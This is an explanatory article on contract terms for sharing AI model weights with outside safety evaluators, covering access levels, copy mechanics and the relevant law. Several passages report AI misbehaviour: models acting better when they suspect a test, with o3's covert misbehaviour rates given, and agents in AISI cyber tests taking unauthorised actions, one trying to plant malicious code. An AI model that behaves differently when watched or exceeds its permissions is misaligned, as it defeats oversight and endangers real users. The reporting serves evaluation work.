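# Access-control terms for confidential model weights shared with external evaluators

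## Model weights, external evaluators and the access each test needs

Access-control terms for model weights are the parts of a contract that set who outside an AI company may use its model's weights, on which machines, for what purpose and until when. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually keeps them secret because anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model without the developer. But some safety tests require outsiders to work with the weights, or with the internal states that a computer calculates from them. Contracts for secret material often forbid the recipient to make any copy, but a computer has to copy the weights file to run the model. How much this matters depends on the test, since most tests need much less than a copy of the file.

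### The weights as a file

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which combines it with large tables of weights. After the last layer, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

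The example throughout is a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights (also called parameters). Each weight takes up 2 bytes, so the file is 800 GB. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which means that each token is represented by a list of 16,384 numbers as it passes from layer to layer. These numbers are the model's activations. For one token, they take up 32,768 bytes at a single layer and about 4.1 MB across all 126. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using the same weights. An outside organisation has six weeks to evaluate this model.

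Model weights that take up 800 GB fit on one portable drive. Ten accelerator chips with 80 GB of memory each would barely hold them, and running the model takes further memory, but cloud companies rent out machines with enough. When users can reach a model only through an application programming interface (API), which passes their prompts to the developer's servers and returns the answers, the developer can read the logs, tighten a filter or close an account. The developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody else is running, and receives no signal that the copy exists. Whoever holds the file can make exact copies of it and train the model to stop refusing requests. A court can order a known recipient to delete the file, but that does not stop recipients whom nobody can identify.

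In the best-known precedent, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) classify the case as accidental exposure and attribute it to human error, technical error and inadequate protection.

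### Who the external evaluators are

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the model or its safeguards. Some are non-profits, such as METR, which measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing. Others are specialist firms, such as Irregular in cybersecurity. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Governments also have their own institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its listed work for 2026 includes cyber-attack simulations and attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

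The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, distinguishes three jobs for external evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. The access an evaluator needs depends on the job. An evaluator checking whether a test design is sound may need only documents, but one applying independent methods needs the model.

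Most of this testing is voluntary, and the developer sets the conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who share non-public information usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. Developers can also stop granting access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested its predecessor and had earlier received non-public configurations and internal security information.

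### Three depths of access

Evaluators and developers commonly distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access lets the evaluator see or change some of the model's internals, and white-box access extends this to all of them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these loose terms into three access levels, each combining a depth of model access, an amount of information and a length of time.

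AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, but it is broader than an ordinary customer's access. The evaluator can also query versions from earlier in training and "helpful-only" versions that lack the training to refuse, read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and switch the safety filters on and off. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how each token is picked, the filters' responses, and log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. AL3 adds full access to activations, logits and gradients (the values used in training to decide which way to adjust each weight), fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more than 20. The example evaluation lasts six weeks, or 30 business days,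 so it would be long enough for any level. Real evaluations have often been shorter; the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues link the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the link is their own reading of the code, and they built the levels from public information about what companies provide. The levels also leave two points open that matter in a contract. The smaller one is whether AL2 includes viewing activations, which the general taxonomy places under grey-box access but the levels list only at AL3. The larger one is whether AL3 includes a copy of the weights file. Charnock and colleagues don't list one, and they expect developers to provide white-box methods through an API or on site while keeping the weights on their own servers. Hurel and colleagues adopt the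 same three levels but describe AL3 as including full access to the weights. A contract that grants "white-box access" without further detail therefore doesn't settle whether the evaluator gets the file.

### What each kind of test requires

The simplest test is a question set, in which the evaluator sends prompts and scores the answers. Log-probabilities make this test more precise. Suppose the example model gives one particular dangerous answer with probability 0.001. An evaluator who sees only text must sample about a thousand answers to expect to see it once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that probability from a single pass over the answer.

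Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. An evaluator might use it to test whether a little further training restores an ability that safety training seemed to remove. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so applying it to all of them in the example model produces a second 800 GB file. The evaluator can start the training run and query the fine-tuned model without receiving the original file or the new one.

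Probing reads a model's activations. The evaluator runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and deceptive statements, records the 16,384 numbers at one layer, and fits a small classifier that separates the sets. The simplest probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the recorded list, w is a list of 16,384 learned coefficients and b is a single number. A high result on a new prompt is evidence that the model internally represents deception, even if its text looks honest. Steering changes the activations during a run by replacing h with h + αv at a chosen layer, where v is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the changed values. A negative α suppresses the concept.

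Offline replication means rerunning a test on a machine cut off from the developer. The developer then cannot see the questions, which keeps a secret benchmark out of training data, and cannot change the model between runs.

The table sets these tests against the levels. Its last two columns follow from how each method works; no published standard contains them.

| Test | Least access that serves it | Must a computer run the weights? | Must a person hold them? |
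|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | AL1 (AL2 if the test uses log-probabilities) | Yes, in the ordinary way | No |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 on the evaluator's data; AL3 with the evaluator's own objective | Yes, and the run creates changed weights | No |
| Activation probing | Read access to activations: grey-box in the taxonomy, listed at AL3 | Yes, while recording internal states | No |
| Steering | AL3, or an interface that applies the change on request | Yes, while altering internal states | No |
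| Offline replication | A complete copy away from the developer's servers, which AL3 does not list | Yes, on a separate machine | Only if the evaluator insists on a readable copy |

Even for the tests in the last row, giving the evaluator the weights is a choice. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which a secure enclave, hardware whose memory its operator cannot read, ran a Google model on secret questions without giving the evaluator the weights. The paper also lists probing, steering, log-likelihood audits and offline verification as tests for which many evaluators require "direct access to model weights". If that means holding the file, it is too strong for the first three, which require a program that runs on the weights and returns the right intermediate numbers. The developer can operate that program.

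### The RUSI access–risk matrix

A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, has made the most detailed public attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of harm. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

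The resulting matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of eight risks. High means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and low means it contributes indirectly. The three rows that concern the model itself are shown below.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals |
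|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how the developer built it | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypass of safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its term | Medium | Not rated | High |

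Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall. For someone worried mainly about a leaked file, the column on reading matters more because it has high ratings for both theft and accidental exposure. The querying column also matters, since an evaluator with only API access can still help a thief by collecting enough answers to train an imitation. The matrix comes with a list of technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk except manipulation of the model.

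These ratings are expert judgement, and the taskforce presents them as indicative. They describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how often attacks happen. Some of the threats are hypothetical, companies disclose few incidents, and many of the examples do not involve evaluators. The study does not cover government regulators.

Another problem with using the matrix in a negotiation is that its "Reading internals" row combines activations, weights and architecture. The row is rated high for theft because weights can be removed directly, but an evaluator who receives activations through an interface has no file to remove. That evaluator may still learn something about the design, but a developer who cites the rating to refuse activation probing is applying a judgement about weight access to activation access.

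### The argument over white-box access

The older argument for deeper access is that a black-box evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and the rest may include a hidden trigger or an unusual way around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite work on openly available models in which methods that use the models' internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting alone had missed.

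A newer argument for white-box access is that some models can recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Evaluation awareness sometimes shows in the chain of thought, where several recent models have remarked that they seemed to be under evaluation. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing such remarks from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

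A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates activations into words on its Claude Mythos Preview, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Another such method put the rate at 16%. On this basis, Apollo Research asks that evaluators have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. If a developer steers its own model to suppress evaluation awareness during tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

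Apollo Research carries out this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the answer. The figures are still hard to dismiss, because they point to a weakness in the method that better question sets may not fix. They support some requests more directly than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which can be done without access to activations. Measuring unspoken awareness did require activations, but Anthropic made those measurements itself, so they show that the technique finds something but not how much an outsider would add. An outsider would add independence, because a third party without access has to trust what the developer reports from its own probes. Apollo Research's list of requests does not include a copy of the weights, and it expects sensitive work to take place in protected, isolated environments.

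Developers have several reasons to limit evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with weights and training data protected, and to prove that they can handle sensitive access before they get it. It adds that a representative version of the model with existing documentation may be enough for open-ended testing. Evaluators can also learn about a model's internals through an interface. Every set of logits is a linear function of the last layer's list of numbers, so someone who collects enough complete sets can work out the model's width (16,384 in the example). Charnock and colleagues cite research that also recovers parameters, and they warn that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a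 release.

An evaluator's own systems can also fail. Ticong reports that during cyber tests in 2026, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the provider's safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. No weights leaked, but a developer deciding whether to give an outside body an 800 GB weight file has reason to ask how well that body contains the models it runs.

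Much of this disagreement is about whether evaluators should hold a copy of the weights, but the tests that Apollo Research wants only require running computations on them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators read activations and steer the model there. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 access today without significant security risk. The risk of AL3 access is harder to judge because reverse engineering becomes a greater risk as the evaluator takes away more internal data, though a contract can limit how much it takes.

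### How rare transfers are

In practice, external evaluators have been given much less than the weights themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists API access as the deepest access OpenAI gave outside testers, including to versions without safety filters or refusal training, and lists no continuous period of access longer than three weeks. In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The article is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company.

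Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the privacy-software group OpenMined, write that most evaluators struggle to obtain copies of the weights of the most capable, or frontier, models. Those who succeed tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for example as its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received frontier weights in readable form to protect a benchmark, though this does not rule out outsiders having held copies for other reasons.

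The record is unclear on other motives. Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as probing and steering, but they name none. Ten months earlier, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The two statements are consistent if "direct access" includes employees and people working inside the developer's systems, or if practice changed during 2026. There is some sign of change, as Goodfire, which specialises in reading model internals, says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models, though Mother Jones points out that nobody has explained what the phrase means.

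## Why a ban on copying cannot work for digital files

The draft agreement for an evaluator who receives a weights file will probably start from ordinary confidentiality wording, which restricts copying. Neuralmagic (2020), a company that made software for running neural networks, used a typical version in its evaluation licence. The customer may run the product on one server but may not "copy, or otherwise reproduce the Product in whole or in part" unless the agreement expressly permits it. The strictest version forbids all copying. A recipient can obey that rule with a paper document but not with a digital file, because a computer has to copy a file to use it.

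No contract for sharing a developer's secret weights with an external evaluator appears to be public. American companies file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but may leave out passages that are both immaterial and treated as private. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, an index of contracts filed by a maker of AI chips, marks several as incomplete. A weight-sharing contract could be unnoticed in some company's filings, and the public version might still lack its copying clause. The nearest published wording comes from templates, general licences such as Neuralmagic's, and the licence under which NVIDIA (2024) lets customers evaluate its software and models.

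### From the developer's storage to a running model

Suppose the evaluator in the running example receives the 800 GB file and runs it on its own equipment. The evaluator has a shared storage system that keeps three replicas of every file in case a disk fails, and one server with 2 TB of main memory and eight accelerator chips of 192 GB each. Its IT department keeps one backup of the shared storage and one snapshot of the server's disk, both on other machines. The total number of copies depends on this set-up and excludes the developer's own copies.

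To deliver the file, the developer's computer reads it piece by piece into a buffer, an area of memory that holds data in transit, and sends each piece over the network. The evaluator's computer collects the pieces in its own buffer and writes them to storage. Each piece spends only a fraction of a second in a buffer, but the whole file passes through. The storage system then writes three full copies to different disks and shows its users a single file, all before anyone at the evaluator has opened it.

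Next, the staff make a fourth full copy on the server's local disk, which is usually faster to read. The program that runs the model may also need the weights arranged differently. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loading system that prepares the weights once in advance by dividing them among the chips, reducing their precision and changing their layout. If the evaluator saves a rearranged file at the original precision, it has a fifth full copy. At a quarter of the precision, the file would take up only 200 GB, and the parties could argue about whether it is a copy.

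To start the model, the server reads the file into main memory. In the usual path, described in *UMLoad* (2026), the operating system places the contents in its page cache, which holds recently read files. The loading program then passes the contents to the accelerator, directly or through a staging buffer.

The page cache, where the operating system keeps file data in memory, can hold a copy of the weights after the program that loaded them has exited. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports starting a 16.38 GB model as a fresh program five times from network storage and five times from a local disk. Initialisation took 11.07 seconds from the network and 10.90 seconds from the disk, almost the same, because the operating system had kept the weights in memory after the first read. When the researchers emptied the cache, reads ran at 34.7 MB per second from the network and 130 MB per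 second from the local disk, against roughly 10 GB per second from the cache. At those speeds, the 800 GB file would take 6.4 hours, 1.7 hours or 80 seconds to read, so engineers have a good reason to keep the extra copies. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports similar reuse on a training cluster with 504 accelerators, where restarted jobs read data that the cache had kept from an earlier session.

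Each of the eight accelerators then receives an eighth of the weights, about 100 GB, so together they hold one full copy and often a little more. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model whose file is almost the same size as the example's. It takes up 805 GB on disk and 217 GB on each of four accelerators, for a total of 868 GB. The total is larger because each accelerator needs its own copy of some tables, and the layout used for calculation is less compact than the one on disk.

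Finally, the snapshot records the server's disk at one moment, including both the original file and the rearranged one, and the backup records the file in shared storage. Some systems save space by storing only what has changed, but they can still restore the whole file.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Would the evaluator's staff know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network buffers | Pieces, and in turn the whole file | Fractions of a second | Rarely |
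| Shared storage | 3 full copies | Until someone deletes the file | They see one |
| Server's local disk | 1 full copy | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Rearranged file on the same disk | 1 full copy | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Page cache in main memory | 1 full copy | Until the system needs the space or restarts | Often not |
| Staging buffers | Pieces | Usually until loading ends | Rarely |
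| Accelerator memory | 1 full copy in eight parts | Until the model stops running | Yes |
| Disk snapshot | 2 full copies | Until the retention period ends | Often not |
| Backup of shared storage | 1 full copy | Until the retention period ends | Often not |

The total is ten full copies, plus the pieces in the buffers. Eight would survive a power cut. The staff deliberately made four: the download, the local file, the rearranged file and the running model. Routine software made the other six, and the people running the evaluation may never learn of them.

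A second server with the same set-up would add six more full copies. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes that even when a loading system distributes a model across servers, each server receives and keeps its own copy. Copying can also be very fast. In tests with up to eight receiving servers, Zhu and colleagues copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro from one server's accelerators to the others' in about 0.32 seconds. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model, data flows the other way, from the accelerators through a staging buffer to storage, and every saved version gets its own replicas and backups.

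An evaluator who runs the weights on a rented server may be unable to see all the additional copies made there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that a cloud provider usually has an administrative interface that lets its operators duplicate a customer's running service. It also warns that insecure backups can undo the protection that weights receive while the model runs.

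An evaluator could reduce the number of full copies to one by turning off replication, backups, snapshots and caching, and streaming the weights directly into the accelerators. It could not eliminate that last copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that running a model requires fully decrypted weights because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers were still too immature for large models in 2025.

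### What a literal ban does to the parties

A clause that says "the recipient shall make no copies" puts the evaluator in breach once delivery is complete, because the evaluator's storage system has by then made three copies. The developer knew that sending the file would create at least one. The clause is hardest on the evaluators who take their promises most seriously, because if their lawyers notice the problem, they must refuse to sign or negotiate an exception. An evaluator that does not read the clause closely, or does not intend to follow it, can sign at once.

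A ban on copying does not help a security team decide which copies to prevent, which to encrypt and which to ignore. A piece of the file held in a network buffer for a tenth of a second breaches the ban, and so does a full copy on a portable drive in somebody's bag.

Loading a model copies it into memory, so a ban on all copies puts every evaluator in breach and lets the developer choose whom to accuse and when. NVIDIA's licence avoids this problem by permitting copies, but it contains two terms that would be risky alongside such a ban. A party can end the agreement immediately if the other breaches its licence rights or confidentiality duties, and failing to enforce a term does not waive it. A developer that combined these terms with a ban on all copies could ignore the copy in the page cache for weeks, then end the agreement over it when the evaluator reports an unwelcome result. No such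 dispute is known, but the wording would allow one. The risk matters more in safety testing than in most software licences because the evaluator's job is to find faults in the developer's product.

Some serious losses involve no copying of the file. One is distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers. NVIDIA has a separate term that forbids using outputs to improve other AI models, and Terms.Law's *Model Weights NDA Templates* lists an anti-distillation clause separately from its restrictions on copying. An evaluator could also let a stranger use the running model or, if the developer delivered the weights on a portable drive, give that drive away.

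### What courts have counted as a copy

American copyright law defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is "fixed". The work must be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". Judges have had to decide how this definition applies to computers.

In *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc.* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that loading software into a computer's main memory makes a copy. Peak repaired MAI's computers. When its technicians switched on a customer's machine, the machine loaded MAI's operating system from disk into memory, and the technicians then read the error log. The court counted this as copying because what was in memory was stable enough for a technician to use. MAI's customers had a licence to use the software, and the court accepted that this use "necessarily includes" loading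 it. Peak had no such licence, so its loading infringed. Congress exempted this kind of repair work in 1998 but left the reasoning about memory in place.

The orders in the case show that the word "copying" alone does not make clear what a ban covers. When the trial court permanently banned Peak from copying MAI's software, it specified that copying included loading software into memory. The appeals court then suspended the part of the ban that stopped Peak from loading the software for maintenance while the appeal continued.

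The Second Circuit's *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008) reached the opposite result for much shorter storage. The cable company Cablevision planned a remote video recorder that passed television programmes through two buffers. One held at most 0.1 seconds of programming and the other 1.2 seconds before new data overwrote it. The court held that a copy exists only if a medium embodies the work and does so for more than a transitory time. The buffers met the first requirement because the entire programme passed through them piece by piece, but they failed the second, so their contents were not copies. The judges read *MAI* as deciding that loading a program into memory can make a copy, not that it always does, and they assumed that MAI's software had stayed in memory for at least several minutes. Stanford CIS (2008), a university centre for internet law, noted that a third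 appeals court had already disagreed with *MAI* indirectly in 2004.

The network buffers in the example resemble Cablevision's. The page cache and the accelerators could hold the weights for most of the six weeks, which is much closer to the situation in *MAI*. The two rulings leave open how to treat copies that last between 1.2 seconds and several minutes, and a copy in a staging buffer might last any length of time in that range.

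Under the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Redigi Inc* (2018), sending the example model makes a copy even if the developer deletes its own file block by block during the transfer. ReDigi ran an online market for second-hand music files. Its software cut a file into blocks of about 4,000 bytes and deleted each block from the seller's computer before forwarding it, so the complete file never existed in two places. The court held that storing the file on ReDigi's server fixed it in a new object, which is a reproduction whatever happens to the original. An ordinary transfer deletes nothing from the sender's computer, so it leaves complete files at both ends.

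European law starts with a wider definition and then makes an exception. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) gives authors control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", of the whole work or part of it. That covers every row of the table. Article 5(1) then exempts some temporary copies, and the European Court of Justice's *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009) set out five conditions, all of which a copy must meet:

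- It exists only for a time.
- It is either "transient" or "incidental".
- It belongs to a technological process that could not work without it.
- Its only purpose is to enable a lawful use, or a network transmission between third parties by an intermediary.
- It has no economic significance of its own.

Infopaq scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans to text and searched for its customers' keywords. It deleted the scans and text files but printed each keyword with the five words on either side. The court ruled that a copy is transient only if the process deletes it automatically once it is no longer needed, because a person might not delete it. The scans and text files might qualify if the process deleted them automatically. The printed 11-word extract did not, since it would last until somebody destroyed the paper.

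By that test, the page cache has a fair chance of being transient because the operating system clears it automatically. The file on the local disk would probably fail because it stays until a person removes it. The CJEU was more generous in later rulings. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), it accepted that people may start and end the technological process. The court also exempted the copies that web browsing leaves on a user's screen and in the browser's cache, according to a case summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers. But the exemption for running software depends on a "lawful use", which the directive's preamble explains as one that the rightholder has authorised or the law does not restrict. Article 5(1) therefore doesn't settle what an evaluation agreement allows, and a lawyer has to consult the agreement itself.

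These are all copyright rulings, and none decides what "copy" means in a contract. The parties can define the word more widely or more narrowly than any statute, and if they don't, a court will interpret it in the context of their agreement. The directive expressly does not affect contract law, confidentiality or trade secrets, and the EU has separate rules for computer programs. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, because *Infopaq* limited protection to an author's own intellectual creation, and an automated training run produces the numbers in a weights file. The cases matter to a drafter because experienced judges reached different answers about data in a computer's memory even when they had a statutory definition, and a no-copy clause usually doesn't include one.

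### The defence of the clause

A developer's lawyer could fairly reply to much of this that courts generally try to give an agreement a workable meaning, and an evaluation agreement that forbids running the model has none. A judge would probably read "copies" as extra copies to keep or pass on, or find an implied permission for those the evaluation needs. In *MAI*, the standard licence prohibited "copying" except for one working copy and one backup, but the Ninth Circuit still accepted that a customer's permitted use included loading the software into memory. The lawyer could add that a broad ban saves the developer from having to predict every way a file might leak, and requires whoever made a copy to justify it.

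Implied permission to copy would probably protect an evaluator whom a developer sued merely for loading the model, but it helps less with other copies. Running the model does not require a backup, so permission to make one is harder to imply. It is also unclear whose copies the permission covers. In *MAI*, the customer could load the software but the customer's own repair company could not, which is an awkward precedent for an evaluator who rents servers or employs contractors. Other terms in the agreement may also exclude implied permission. NVIDIA's licence, like many others, excludes any right that arises "by implication, estoppel or otherwise". If a developer combined that clause with a bare ban on copies, it would weaken the evaluator's best argument.

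Courts would also be too slow to clarify the ban. The evaluator has six weeks and must decide on the first day whether to switch off the nightly backup, but a ruling on whether the ban covers backups would come long after the work had finished.

An implied permission also hurts the developer, because it does not specify which machines may hold the weights, how many copies may be made or who may use them. If the weights appear on the evaluator's second server, the developer has to prove that nobody could have thought that copy reasonable. The broad ban therefore protects the file less than it seems to, because the exceptions that make it workable are unwritten.

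### "Except as necessary for the purpose"

Drafters often qualify the ban by forbidding copies "except as necessary for the purpose". This is better than a bare ban because it confirms in writing that the evaluator may run the model, but the parties can still disagree about which copies are "necessary". NVIDIA goes further, with a six-month agreement that lets the recipient "install and use copies" for internal testing and evaluation.

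Courts can read that word strictly. American law lets the owner of a program copy it as "an essential step" in using it. In *MAI*, the Ninth Circuit discussed a 1984 case in which a company had permanently copied Apple's programs onto silicon chips. The trial court there found that the permanent copy was not essential, because a user could load the program into main memory for as long as it was needed. The same argument would rule out most of the copies in the example. The server could read the weights over the network, so the file on the local disk only saves time, though it saves nearly five hours on a first read at the measured speeds. The page cache also only saves time. On the strictest reading, only the copy in the accelerators is necessary.

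On a looser reading, "necessary" means whatever a competent engineer would normally do. That would allow the local file, the rearranged file and the cache. It would perhaps also allow the backup, since losing the weights in week four could ruin the evaluation. An evaluator might also argue for the second server, which would finish the question sets sooner. Both readings are reasonable, and together they allow anywhere from one to sixteen full copies.

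The repaired clause also leaves "the purpose" open to interpretation. If the agreement describes the purpose as evaluating the model's safety, an evaluator may think this includes fine-tuning, which creates a new 800 GB file for every saved version. The developer may have expected only prompts and probes. The clause also doesn't specify where a necessary copy may be kept. A researcher working from home might think it necessary to keep the rearranged file, or a compressed version of it, on a personal machine. Finally, the clause sets no date for deleting copies, although a copy needed in week two may not be needed in week seven.

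Terms.Law's template page describes a different restriction, on copying or exporting weights outside "approved environments". The page summarises the clause without quoting it and does not explain how to define an environment. But the developer and the evaluator can list the approved machines and accounts before delivery, which is much easier than agreeing on what is necessary. In the example, they would have to decide whether to list the backup and the disk snapshot, which are on other machines, while the evaluator could still turn them off.

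## What trade secret, export and AI law require

A list of approved machines and accounts also has legal uses outside the contract. Weights are legally protected mainly because they are secret, and a developer can lose that protection by sharing them carelessly. The developer also needs to know who will use the accounts, because US export rules can apply when an evaluator or one of its employees is foreign.

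### Weights as trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Trade secret law suits weights because it protects information regardless of who or what produced it, for as long as the information stays secret. A patent would require the developer to publish information it wants to keep confidential.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two conditions for trade secret protection. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year similarly requires secrecy, commercial value from that secrecy, and "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to preserve it. The weights of a leading model are obviously valuable, so a dispute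 would probably depend on what the developer did to protect them.

A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it with an evaluator who has a duty of confidentiality. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing it to someone without that duty ends the protection. The case is harder when the recipient has signed a restriction that neither side follows, such as a ban on all copying. Two rulings by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggest how a judge might treat that situation.

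In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had given suppliers drawings of its parts. Their agreements required them to return each drawing after filling the order, but Rockwell never enforced this because a supplier might need the drawing again. DEV, a rival, argued that Rockwell had therefore failed to protect its secrets, and the trial judge agreed without holding a trial. The appeals court reversed, holding that whether precautions are reasonable depends on weighing the cost of a further precaution against its benefit, which a judge can rarely do without a trial. Rockwell also had other controls, including a vault for the drawings and limits on who could enter it.

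In *nClosures v. Block* (2014), by contrast, the court refused to enforce a signed confidentiality agreement between nClosures, which designed metal cases for tablet computers, and its manufacturing partner. Apart from the agreement, nClosures had done little to protect its designs. It had not marked the drawings as confidential, restricted access to the computer that held them, or asked the individuals who used them to sign anything.

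Both cases applied Illinois law to drawings, so they are only a rough guide to weights. They suggest that an ignored clause does not destroy protection if other controls work, but adds little if there are none. A ban that the evaluator must break on the first day could even hurt the developer, since a defendant could cite it to argue that the developer did not take its own restrictions seriously. Access logs and a list of approved machines are better evidence because the developer can show that people used them.

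Trade secret law also has limits that a contract cannot remove. The American statute protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. If a company's confidentiality agreement with an individual contractor omits notice of this immunity, the company cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the statute. After a leak, the developer can still sue whoever leaked the file, but once the weights are widely available they are no longer secret, and trade secret law offers little further protection.

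### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright would survive a leak, and a developer could enforce it against people who never signed an agreement, but it may not cover weights. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own. In the example model, a training algorithm, not a person, sets all 400 billion weights.

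No court is known to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. A developer could argue that it does because its staff chose the training data, the architecture and the training method, and because the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright does protect. But these choices affect the numbers without anyone expressing anything in them. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and a table of weights looks more like a machine's settings than a piece of writing. A developer has a much stronger claim to copyright in the code that runs the model, because programmers usually write at least some of it.

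The originality test in *Infopaq* creates the same problem in Europe. The EU also has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to assemble, but in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) the European Court of Justice held that investment in creating the data does not count. Training creates the weights, so this right probably does not cover them either. A developer therefore cannot safely rely on copyright to cover what the contract omits.

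### When access becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, treat sending software or technology out of the United States electronically as an export, as they do shipping goods abroad. They also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. A release can happen through a conversation or when someone inspects an item that reveals the technology.

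Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. If the developer emailed the example model to a British evaluator, it would be exporting the weights but might not need a licence. It is less clear whether the deemed-export rule would apply if the developer handed the file to a British researcher in California, because the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a file of numbers partly resembles. But an architecture document that the same researcher reads in the developer's office could count as technology, so the rule might apply even if the weights stay on site.

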